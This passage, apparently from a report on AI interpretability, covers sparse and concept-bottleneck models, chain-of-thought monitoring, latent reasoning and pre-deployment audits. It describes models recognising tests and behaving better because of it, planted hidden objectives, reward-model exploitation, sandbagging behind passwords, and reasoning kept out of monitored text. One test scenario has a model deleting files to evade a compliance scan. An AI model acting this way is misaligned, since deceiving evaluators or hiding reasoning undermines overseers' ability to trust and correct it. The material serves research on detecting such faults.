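| Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's model had no reliable rule for when they matter. The share with a reliable rule was higher among the weights with the largest effects. Even when a weight has a rule, a person would still have to work out what the weight does.

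*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a report from the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates OpenAI's main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computations. One possible explanation is that fixing thousands of nodes at their averages puts the model in a state it never normally enters. A search for the smallest working circuit might then find one that the whole model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not a perfect measure of faithfulness. Their correct prediction about long lists is harder to dismiss, because they checked it on the whole model.

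### Language models with named concepts

In early 2026, the company Guide Labs released a much larger model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and is readable only near the end rather than at every layer. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a program labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model has to express its activations through these concepts before it chooses a token, much as a concept bottleneck model does. It can also use concepts learned without labels, plus a small remainder for whatever the concepts don't capture.

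The score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. If "aspirin" has a score of 3.0, for example, a concept for medicine might contribute 1.8, an unlabelled concept 0.9 and the remainder 0.3. A user can reduce the medicine concept's contribution and see what the model writes instead. The company also claims that the model can show which words in the prompt mattered and which training texts resemble the output.

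Guide Labs says in *Steerling-8B* that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes through the concept module. If that total includes the unlabelled concepts, the share that people can read is lower, though they can sometimes work out afterwards what those concepts mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling and another for the word "you" in six languages. The company's *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that suppressing the right concepts steered the model away from giving instructions for explosives. This is encouraging, but people who want such instructions would try many other prompts.

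The company's boldest claim is that making a model readable causes a small loss of ability that stays the same as models grow. It trained models with and without concepts across a thousandfold range of computing power, and reports that its measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. The company designed the training method and reported the results itself, and it is extrapolating when it predicts the same for the largest models.

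No independent test of these claims seems to have appeared. An online discussion, also titled *Steerling-8B*, includes the objection that training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no effect on its decisions. This can't be quite right for the last step, since every concept's contribution is part of the score. But a concept labelled "medicine" might also carry other information, as in the concept bottleneck models that leak. Outsiders can check this by running the model and changing its concepts. The other claims would be harder to check, because Guide Labs says the public version doesn't directly support tracing outputs to training data, and the release doesn't include the training code.

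Even if all the company's claims are true, most of Steerling remains unreadable. The concept module contains about 4% of the parameters and comes after the transformer, whose own steps have no labels. In the Dallas example, the module might show that concepts for Texas and capital cities led to "Austin", but it would not show whether the model had reasoned step by step or used a shortcut.

Steerling is also far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Guide Labs says it comes within about 10% of the average score of open models of similar size, although training those models took roughly two to 16 times as much computing power. The models it beats include Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. Steerling still loses much less ability than OpenAI's sparse models do, largely because Guide Labs tried to make much less of the model readable.

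Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This could change how courts predict arrests, but it would not affect the leading chatbots, because no interpretable model performs as well as they do. She also suggests a weaker rule: anyone who introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule would be useful for language models too. A hospital that wants to sort referral letters by urgency may not need the best model available, and the report would show how many more letters an interpretable model would sort incorrectly.

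## Do some architectures resist explanation more than others?

An architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers and the connections between them. Developers mostly choose one for its speed and performance, and a faster design may also be harder to explain. Someone who says a new design is harder to explain could mean any of three things.

An architecture might resist explanation because its models leave no readable record of their reasoning. To support this, researchers would have to show that a model works through intermediate steps, that its answer depends on them, and that people can't read them. Another possibility is that existing tools don't work on the architecture. The evidence for that would be a tool that works on one architecture but fails on another of similar ability, even after researchers adapt the tool. Finally, a model's computation might have no short description,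 in which case better tools would not help. This is the hardest to establish, because nobody can calculate the length of the shortest description. Experiments can only show that descriptions of one kind of network are consistently longer or less accurate than descriptions of another kind that does the same task.

### Why language models reason in text

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why long calculations depend on this text. In a transformer, information moves from layer to layer until the last layer produces a token. Earlier layers can use the results of later ones only by reading that token. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through the text.

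Suppose a model has four layers, each of which can do one multiplication. Multiplying ten numbers one after another takes nine multiplications, so the model has to write down an intermediate result at least twice. Models learn from human writing, so by default they use words in roughly their ordinary sense, though the model could in principle write its results in a private code.

Developers can therefore have a second program read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit a flaw in their training or sabotage a task often write in their reasoning that they are doing so. But a model has to write out its reasoning only when a task is too long to do in its activations. On easier tasks, it may do so out of habit. Some dangerous actions may need very little reasoning, and even on a hard task, the reasoning that reveals misbehaviour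 could stay in the activations while the harmless part appears in the text.

### How written reasoning can mislead

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer or includes steps that did not. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 was unfaithful in both ways, although it came after the answer and so was not a chain of thought.

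Researchers can look for idle reasoning steps by stopping a model early and making it answer. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) did this with small language models they had trained to write out their reasoning. On logic problems, the models needed between 47% and 98% of their written reasoning to reach their final answer, so in the lowest case more than half of the text made no difference to the answer. This rate measures only one kind of unfaithfulness, since a model may need every step it writes and still leave out something else that influenced its answer.

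*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring a chain of thought on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning the answer requires). Another language model can do the scoring cheaply. A chain of thought could score well on both and still be unfaithful, for example if it gives a textbook solution when the model reached its answer by a shortcut.

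Korbak and colleagues warned in July 2025 that developers could easily lose what readability there is in models' reasoning. Much of the training of reasoning models now rewards correct final answers, however the model reaches them. That reward does nothing to keep the reasoning legible, and earlier research suggests that such training can pull models away from ordinary English. If developers reward the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to omit whatever they would penalise. Even rewarding answers that look good could have some of this effect, because many of the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning. All these risks come from training and would exist even if nobody changed the transformer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor.

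Korbak and colleagues also list a risk that comes from architecture, which is that a model able to reason at length in its activations may not need to write its reasoning down.

### Coconut: feeding activations back as input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built such a model at Meta and called the method Coconut. In an ordinary language model, the next token depends on h, the activations of the last layer. The model then looks up e(token), the list of numbers that represents this token, and takes it as the next input. Coconut leaves out the token:

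Ordinary model: h → token → e(token) → first layer

Coconut: h → first layer

A marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to text after a fixed number of latent steps. The model is GPT-2, a small, old language model with about 50,000 possible tokens, so each token it picks passes on at most 16 bits. The vector h has 768 numbers and can hold much more, perhaps including several possible next steps at once.

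Training starts with problems whose solutions people or programs have written out. In each stage, the researchers replace another written step with latent ones, until no written steps remain. The table shows the share of correct answers on school math problems and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories.

| Method | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
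| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's training stages without latent steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Hao and colleagues argue that on ProsQA, Coconut explores several paths in parallel. When they made it switch to words after one latent step in one puzzle, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After two latent steps, it gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which lay on a path through a different category. A model that had already written "lempus" might not have been able to switch to that path.

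The last row of the table casts doubt on how much this search matters. A model that went through the same stages of training but had no latent steps did almost as well on ProsQA. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut short the latent steps of trained models, the answers to logic puzzles almost never changed, even when they removed the steps entirely. The gain seems to come from the training. On these puzzles, the latent steps are hardly a hidden chain of reasoning, because the answer doesn't depend on them.

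### Reading the latent steps

The latent steps did matter for mathematics, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to interpret them in that setting. They studied Coconut and a similar method, CODI, each applied to GPT-2 and to a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion parameters. They mainly used the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a computation into token probabilities. The model normally does this conversion only at the end.

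In one problem, the model must work out how long someone spent on three crosswords of ten minutes each and eight sudokus of five minutes each. Successive latent steps in Coconut decoded to 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer. To check whether this was typical, a program searched the ten most likely tokens at each step for every number in a known solution. It found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that a model had answered correctly, depending on the model. It found solutions taken from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the matches weren't simply due to chance.

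Those percentages give the models credit for numbers that appear in the question. Without that credit, the share fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, because they stored results but not the numbers used to compute them. A reader can work out that 30 came from 3 × 10, but has to supply the multiplication.

In a second test, which did not require knowing the solution, the researchers changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded number changed to match. If each crossword took 12 minutes, for instance, the 30 should become 36. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could assemble a full chain of reasoning in 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and in 67% when it had to pass all three. Their success rate was much lower when the model was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points. This makes the method less useful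 for finding out why a model made a mistake, although a missing chain could itself serve as a warning.

Neither test shows that the model used the numbers. To show that, researchers would have to change a latent step and see whether the answer changes, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped Texas for California. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that altering Coconut's latent steps had little effect on its reasoning, and concludes that the steps serve mainly as placeholders. This fits the results on logic puzzles better than those on mathematics, where removing the steps does lower accuracy. The length of the problem may matter too. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Liang and Pan used the logit lens in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) and found intermediate results in latent steps when a task had fewer than three stages.

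So far, when latent steps help a model reach its answer, researchers can often read them. But the models were small and had learned from written solutions, which may be why their activations still resemble written arithmetic. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without gradually replacing written steps, it got 14.4% of the mathematics problems right, no better than a model that answered immediately. If someone finds a way to train latent reasoning from scratch, researchers using the logit lens may find no familiar words or numbers.

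### Models that repeat a block of layers

A model can also do more reasoning between tokens by sending the activations through the same layers several times, a design called recurrent depth or looping. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its layout as two layers that prepare the input, four that form a loop, and two that produce the token. When the loop runs 16 times, the activations pass through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight.

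Huginn still writes tokens and can write a chain of thought. Ordinary transformers also do computation in every layer that doesn't appear in the text, so Huginn's looping differs only in degree. With 24 repeats, Huginn does as many layers of processing per token as an ordinary 100-layer model. But a developer can add repeats without making the model larger, and each one allows a longer calculation before the model has to write anything.

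Lu and colleagues tested whether Huginn works through simple sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 in hidden steps. If it does, 6 should become a likely token before 7. In the 67 suitable problems that Huginn got right, the intermediate and final answers both rose quickly in the early repeats, and the final answer generally ranked higher. The researchers found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, but did not rule it out.

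They also found that the result depended on the decoding method. After the loop's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while passing the same activations through Huginn's two final layers before decoding them gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. At the loop's first layer, only the logit lens gave numbers. Someone who tried only one of these methods could easily have concluded that half of the model was unreadable.

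A failure to find sophisticated hidden reasoning in Huginn also means little, because the model can barely solve school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. When it had to answer directly, it got 3.1% right with four repeats and 4.9% with 32, and further repeats did not help. With written reasoning, it got 24.9% right, or 38.1% under more lenient marking.

Looping may help researchers in one respect. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that the activations in looped models often settle into a cycle, with each layer of the loop producing nearly the same output on every pass. Each cycle also tends to go through the same broad stages of processing that an ordinary model goes through once. If that holds generally, a researcher who understands one cycle would understand much of the rest, and would not need a separate explanation for each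 of 68 layers.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that OpenAI has already used recurrent depth in part of a leading model, GPT-6 Astra. The company's researchers say they limited the looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to get harder anyway, for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Those companies have a commercial reason to do so, because looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power in studies Kahn cites.

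### Do tools made for transformers work elsewhere?

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three interpretability tools designed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV. A transformer can access every earlier token, whereas these two models keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, called the state, and update it with each new token. Researchers class both as recurrent networks, and Mamba is also a state-space model, a type named after this state.

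The first tool was steering, in which Paulo and colleagues added vectors for seven kinds of behaviour, such as flattering the user or refusing a request, to the models' activations. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It barely changed flattery in either model. For some behaviours, steering had smaller effects in RWKV than in a comparable Llama model, but the effects were more consistent from layer to layer. The researchers could also steer Mamba and RWKV through their recurrent state, which a transformer does not have.

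They then tried the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. Its next-token predictions improved steadily from early layers to late ones, as they do in transformers. The plain logit lens worked badly in Mamba's early layers for the mundane reason that Mamba uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to produce them, so the lens mostly returned the input.

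The last test is the most relevant to safety. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and wrongly when "Bob" did. Linear probes fitted to the activations on Alice's questions still picked out the correct answers to Bob's, even though the model's output was wrong. The best methods kept an AUC above 0.7 when Bob's questions were harder than those used for fitting. Mamba's results were similar to the transformer's.

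These tools carry over because they depend little on the architecture. In all these models, each layer adds its result to a running list of activations, and a probe, lens or steering vector works on that list. Other methods depend more on the transformer. An attribution graph records how strongly each token attends to earlier ones, and the circuit that closes a quotation in OpenAI's sparse model uses attention to find the opening mark. Mamba has no attention to record, so researchers would have to trace how information enters and leaves the state instead.

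The same reasoning suggests rough predictions about mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If each expert adds its result to a shared list of activations, probes and steering can be applied there as before. The computation would be harder for a transcoder to imitate, because it switches between experts. The router's choices are easy to read, but the experts may not correspond to subjects that people would recognise. These predictions are based only on the models' structure, so the tools still need to be tested on them.

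Diffusion models produce an output by repeatedly refining a noisy or incomplete version of it. An observer can inspect each version, but it shows only what the model has produced so far, not why. There is some evidence that diffusion models for text can be built to be interpretable. The improvement with scale that Guide Labs reports for models with its concept module appeared in both diffusion models and ordinary language models, and its Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. But the company designed these models to be interpretable, so the result doesn't show that existing tools would explain a diffusion model without the module.

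### Are larger models harder to explain?

A larger network might be easier to explain than a smaller one, though people often assume the opposite. It has more neurons, so it might not have to store several features in each one.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared how well people could interpret nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or similar unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither model size nor increasing the training data from 1 million to 400 million images made a practical difference. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest.

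The 80% figure also overstated how well people understood the units. At first, the new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least out of the whole collection. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply. People had learned to recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly but had a limited grasp of how it responded to others.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images that gave almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored at chance, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, because they could still rule out the image that looked like the weak examples. Measuring the two models' scores from these baselines reversed their order. This makes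 the 2023 comparison less reliable than it seemed, though the correction covers only two of its nine models.

Colin and colleagues designed a test without that loophole. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in each of six image models, showed people examples of a feature, and asked them to click where it would appear in a new picture. Scores run from 0 to 100, and 50 is chance. Two of the models had the same general design and had learned from labelled images. The larger scored 86 and the smaller 80.3. When people described the features in words, the descriptions were about equally plausible for both models, and people agreed with each other somewhat more about the larger one. Greater size didn't make the features harder to interpret here, though one pair of models can't establish a rule.

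The evidence is thinner for language models. *SAIF* (2025) found that even its smallest autoencoders extracted readable features from models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, while one of the smallest gave almost nothing usable for a model with 2 billion. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists reasons to expect difficulty beyond 70 billion parameters. Components can combine in more ways, superposition may get worse, and each token may depend on many small contributions. These are hypotheses, and the first is the most secure because it is mostly a matter of counting. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results show that size can matter a lot under one training method and little under another. Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model cut the share of reasoning they could verify by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut, but changed it by at most eight for CODI.

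Some of the confusion comes from failing to separate how clear each feature is from how long a full explanation would be. Larger models may have features that are just as clear, but they have more of them. A person who spent one minute on each of the 16 million features in the largest autoencoder trained on GPT-4 would need over 130 years of full-time work, without studying how the features interact. That matters much less to someone who needs only 20 of the features and has a reliable way to find them.

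Looped models can do more computation without getting larger. Huginn's eight layers of weights stay the same size however often the loop runs, so more looping makes the program take longer to follow to an answer but no longer to describe. In the worst case, as with computationally irreducible processes, there may be no shortcut to following every step, but activations that settle into a cycle suggest that shortcuts sometimes exist.

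### Architecture, training or tools?

The evidence is strongest that training affects how easily a model can be explained. In tests by Colin and colleagues, the larger of the two models that learned from labels scored 86. They also tested four general-purpose image models with the same basic design and about the same size, which had learned in other ways, such as by matching pictures to captions. These scored between 71 and 79.7. A model's performance on other tasks did not predict its score. One of the four, DINOv3, scored much higher than its predecessor, and DINOv3's training explicitly encourages features that respond to a small part of the picture.

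There is some evidence that architecture also matters. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that interpretability varies strongly between common image models. Transformers usually score lower, as do the smaller and weaker convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Changes to training, such as adding a penalty that keeps most neurons inactive, could also raise or lower the scores. Since published models usually differ in both architecture and training, comparing them can't cleanly separate the two effects.

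Architecture most clearly affects whether a model leaves a written record of its reasoning. Training can't turn Coconut's latent steps into sentences, so monitoring only the model's text will miss them. Whether researchers with access to the activations can decode those steps has depended on how the model learned and which tool they tried, so it is too early to call any of these designs inherently unexplainable.

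The worrying case is a capable model that learns to reason in its activations without written examples to imitate. None of the decoding experiments covers such a model. Developers can test how close their own models are to this by measuring which tasks they can do when prevented from writing out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues recommend tests of this kind. If a model can complete a dangerous task without writing out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety for that task.

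## Is partial understanding enough to decide whether a system may be used?

Nobody fully understands any of the leading language models, so developers have to decide whether to release one based on partial understanding. That understanding may be enough, or it may miss an important fault. A 2025 release shows how hard it can be to tell which.

### A perfect score that needed checking

Developers often publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an audit that examined the model's activations as well as its behaviour. As far as the company knew, nobody had done this before releasing a leading language model.

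One of the tests used 100 invented scenarios in which a model has a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. In one scenario, the model has been sharing a company's private techniques with students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan may expose this, and that it could delete the files during planned maintenance without leaving a record. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 took none.

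However, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote in over 80% of its answers that the situation looked like a test. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its score is a poor guide to how it will behave in actual use. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic could have discarded the answers that mentioned a test, but the model might also recognise tests without mentioning them.

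The researchers therefore compared the finished model with an earlier version from the same training. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that features related to fake or fictional content had become much more active on the test scenarios. They collected 14 directions in the activations that might represent recognizing a test. Ten were features, and four came from pairs of sentences that described a scenario as either fictional or real, or as either a test or a conversation. They then suppressed each direction by steering while the model worked through the scenarios.

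Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. With the most effective ones, the rate of harmful actions rose from zero to 8–9%. With most of the others, it stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. When the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features equally strongly as a control, the model took no harmful actions. This makes it unlikely that any large enough disturbance would have had the same effect.

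The figure of about 8%, which people often cite as the model's real rate of misbehaviour, is the highest of 14 results. The researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to produce the largest visible effect without garbling the text, and the effect varied between sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Answers that mentioned a test | Harmful actions, normal model | Harmful actions with recognition suppressed |
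|---|---|---|---|
| Motive and opportunity (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

### What the audit could not show

A model that misbehaves in none of 100 test scenarios may still misbehave in rare cases, even if it never recognises a test. A model that misbehaved in 3% of such situations would have about a 5% chance of passing all 100.

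Steering also can't show exactly what the model would do if it took a situation to be real. In the scenario with the students, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. A model that misbehaves without steering usually does discuss this. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning. A direction might also have combined recognising tests with a tendency to behave well, so that suppressing the first weakened the second. The researchers thought this less likely because the sentences they had used did not mention good or bad behaviour, but they could not rule it out.

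The researchers also checked whether the features predicted the behaviour of an unsteered model. They used the earlier version because the finished model mentioned tests too often. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features distinguished harmful from harmless ones only slightly better than chance. Recognising tests therefore seems to be one of several influences on the model's behaviour. The researchers did not find out how it works. They found no growth in features related to deception or secrecy, though they described these experiments as "far from airtight".

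The audit was more useful for a narrower decision, whether to replace Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5. Even under the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 took harmful actions less often than Sonnet 4 did without steering. This comparison may understate Sonnet 4.5's advantage, because Sonnet 4 might also have behaved worse if the researchers had suppressed its recognition of tests. A customer who already used Sonnet 4 therefore had some reason to switch. Someone deciding whether to let either model run a company's computers unsupervised would need to know much more. Anthropic wrote that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to give confidence about how it behaves in the real world.

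Knowing that a test is unreliable can also be useful. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from three groups of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail. The model had often written that it recognised the scenarios as tests, so the company no longer trusted the results to show how the model would behave in real situations.

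### Searching for an objective that researchers had planted

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it never recognised a test, so nobody can check how accurate the audit was. An *auditing game* avoids this problem by giving a model a known fault and asking people to find it without telling them what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Developers often train language models with reward models, programs that score answers. The researchers gave a language model invented documents about flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The language model learned to exploit the flaws, even when this made its answers worse for users. The researchers then trained it to conceal this objective.

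Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tricks to draw the objective out of the model, and searches of the training data.

It is hard to tell how much interpretability helped, because every team that could look inside the model could also search the data. The data included the documents about flawed reward models, so a team could learn a great deal by searching it well, without studying activations. The game is stronger evidence for giving auditors access than for any one tool. The team that failed had neither the weights nor the data, and an outside auditor without them would be in the same position.

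Human teams can't play the same game twice, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave it to AI programs that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). A single program found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it became stuck on an early idea. Running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. One program used the interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the model. The researchers had used the game to develop the programs, so the figures may be too favourable.

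### How often do audits succeed?

Testing a tool on one planted objective can't show whether it works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. The models learned these behaviours either from sample conversations or from documents that described them. The researchers then trained the models not to confess.

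An AI investigator studied each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which did not look inside the model. That tool had another model write many varied openings for texts and showed the investigator how the audited model continued them.

Tools that used activations helped much less, and only with some models. For models that learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse. Steering the models towards honesty reduced success overall, to 22.3%. It often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads, which is another reason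 to be careful with evidence from a steered model.

Even an accurate clue did not always help the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. In another case, autoencoder features related to regulation helped the investigator discover a model's bias against AI laws in eight of 16 attempts, compared with one in 16 using chat alone. But two tools that did not use activations each succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

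These results may underestimate what a skilled person could do, because the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They may also overestimate how easily auditors could find a fault that arose naturally. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its activations, whereas the traces of a natural fault may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same concern about auditing games generally, because a tool that helps auditors find implanted behaviours may not help them find natural ones.

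### Models that hide what they can do

An auditor may also need to know whether a model is concealing dangerous abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations set up a contest between a team that trained models and a team that audited them. Some of the models were trained to do badly on tests unless the input contained a password. The others were harmless, but the first team gave some of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

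The auditors could not reliably tell harmless models from those hiding their ability. They suspected harmless models because of their odd habits and missed one that was hiding its ability. Linear probes, used to look for deception in the activations, seemed more promising than reading the models' answers, but the odd habits also caused false alarms in the probes. The probe results were hard to interpret and check, so the auditors did not know how far to trust them.

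Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding its ability. It also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. A developer who only wants to measure a model's real abilities doesn't need that proof. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but caution that models which hide their abilities for reasons of their own may be harder to deal with than models with a password.

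### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden fault, and that an audit detects 80% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a fault. The audit detects 80 of these and passes 20. It also passes 810 of the 900 sound models. Of the 830 models that pass, 20 have a fault, so a model that passes has about a 2.4% chance of a fault, compared with 10% before the audit.

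The general formula is:

P(fault | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the share of models with a fault, d is the detection rate, and f is the false alarm rate. If p and f both stay at 10%, the result depends heavily on d.

| Share of faults the audit detects | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

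In the last row, the audit is as likely to raise an alarm for a sound model as for a faulty one, so passing it provides no information about whether the model is faulty. Someone who knows only that a model passed can't tell which row applies.

Auditing games do not provide the missing number. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group real models resemble more. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often investigators would raise a false alarm about a sound model. The contest over hidden abilities did include sound models, but Taylor and colleagues say it involved too few models and auditors to estimate any rate.

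The share of models with a fault is unknown too. If it were 30% instead of 10%, the chance of a fault after passing the first audit would be 8.7%. The detection rate may also fall over time. If developers retrain a model whenever an audit finds a problem and then repeat the same audit, the retraining may remove the fault, or it may remove only the signs that the audit can detect.

A second audit helps if it tends to catch what the first one missed. If it has the same rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, it would pass only four of the 20 remaining faulty models and 729 of the 810 sound ones, which lowers the chance that an approved model is faulty to about 0.5%. But if it misses the same 20 faulty models, that chance is 2.7%, slightly higher than after the first audit, because the second has removed some sound models and no faulty ones. Two behavioural tests might both fail because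 the model recognises that it is being tested. Examining activations could add something even if it is less accurate than the best behavioural test, as long as it fails for different reasons.

Partial understanding is more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. If auditors prove that a model pursues a hidden objective, a hospital can refuse to use it, even if the auditors know nothing else about how it works. To approve the model, someone has to argue that the unexamined parts contain nothing dangerous, or that the model could do little harm even if they did.

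### Amodei's target and Nanda's doubts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to make clean results much more informative. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he set his company the goal of developing interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this tool to a brain scan that would show a wide range of faults, including attempts to deceive people or gain power.

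Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that later gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that no current approach, whether it studies behaviour or internals, is likely to show with high confidence that a powerful model is safe. Interpretability tools make errors and leave parts of the network unexplained, so researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

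The two positions are more compatible than they sound. An audit that detected just over half of all problems would literally detect "most" of them, but in the example above, a system that passed would still have an almost 6% chance of having a fault. Amodei could therefore meet his target without providing the strong guarantee that Nanda thinks is unattainable.

Amodei and Nanda disagree more about what is achievable, and the results so far favour Nanda. In AuditBench, tools that use activations did worse than the best behavioural tools, and they helped least with the models that were best at hiding. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports Amodei's view that interpretability can reveal problems that tests miss. But it began with a suspicion that anyone could have formed from the model's answers, and it can't show that researchers would have detected a problem the model never mentioned. To show that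 they had met Amodei's goal, researchers would have to measure how often their methods find natural faults, and nobody has a list of such faults to check against.

### What developers offer as evidence

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a *safety case* for the training of their leading models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. A safety case has to connect each piece of evidence to a claim, so a reader can see where the argument depends on an assumption. For instance, if a developer claimed that a model was safe because it passed an audit, a critic could ask how often such audits detect problems.

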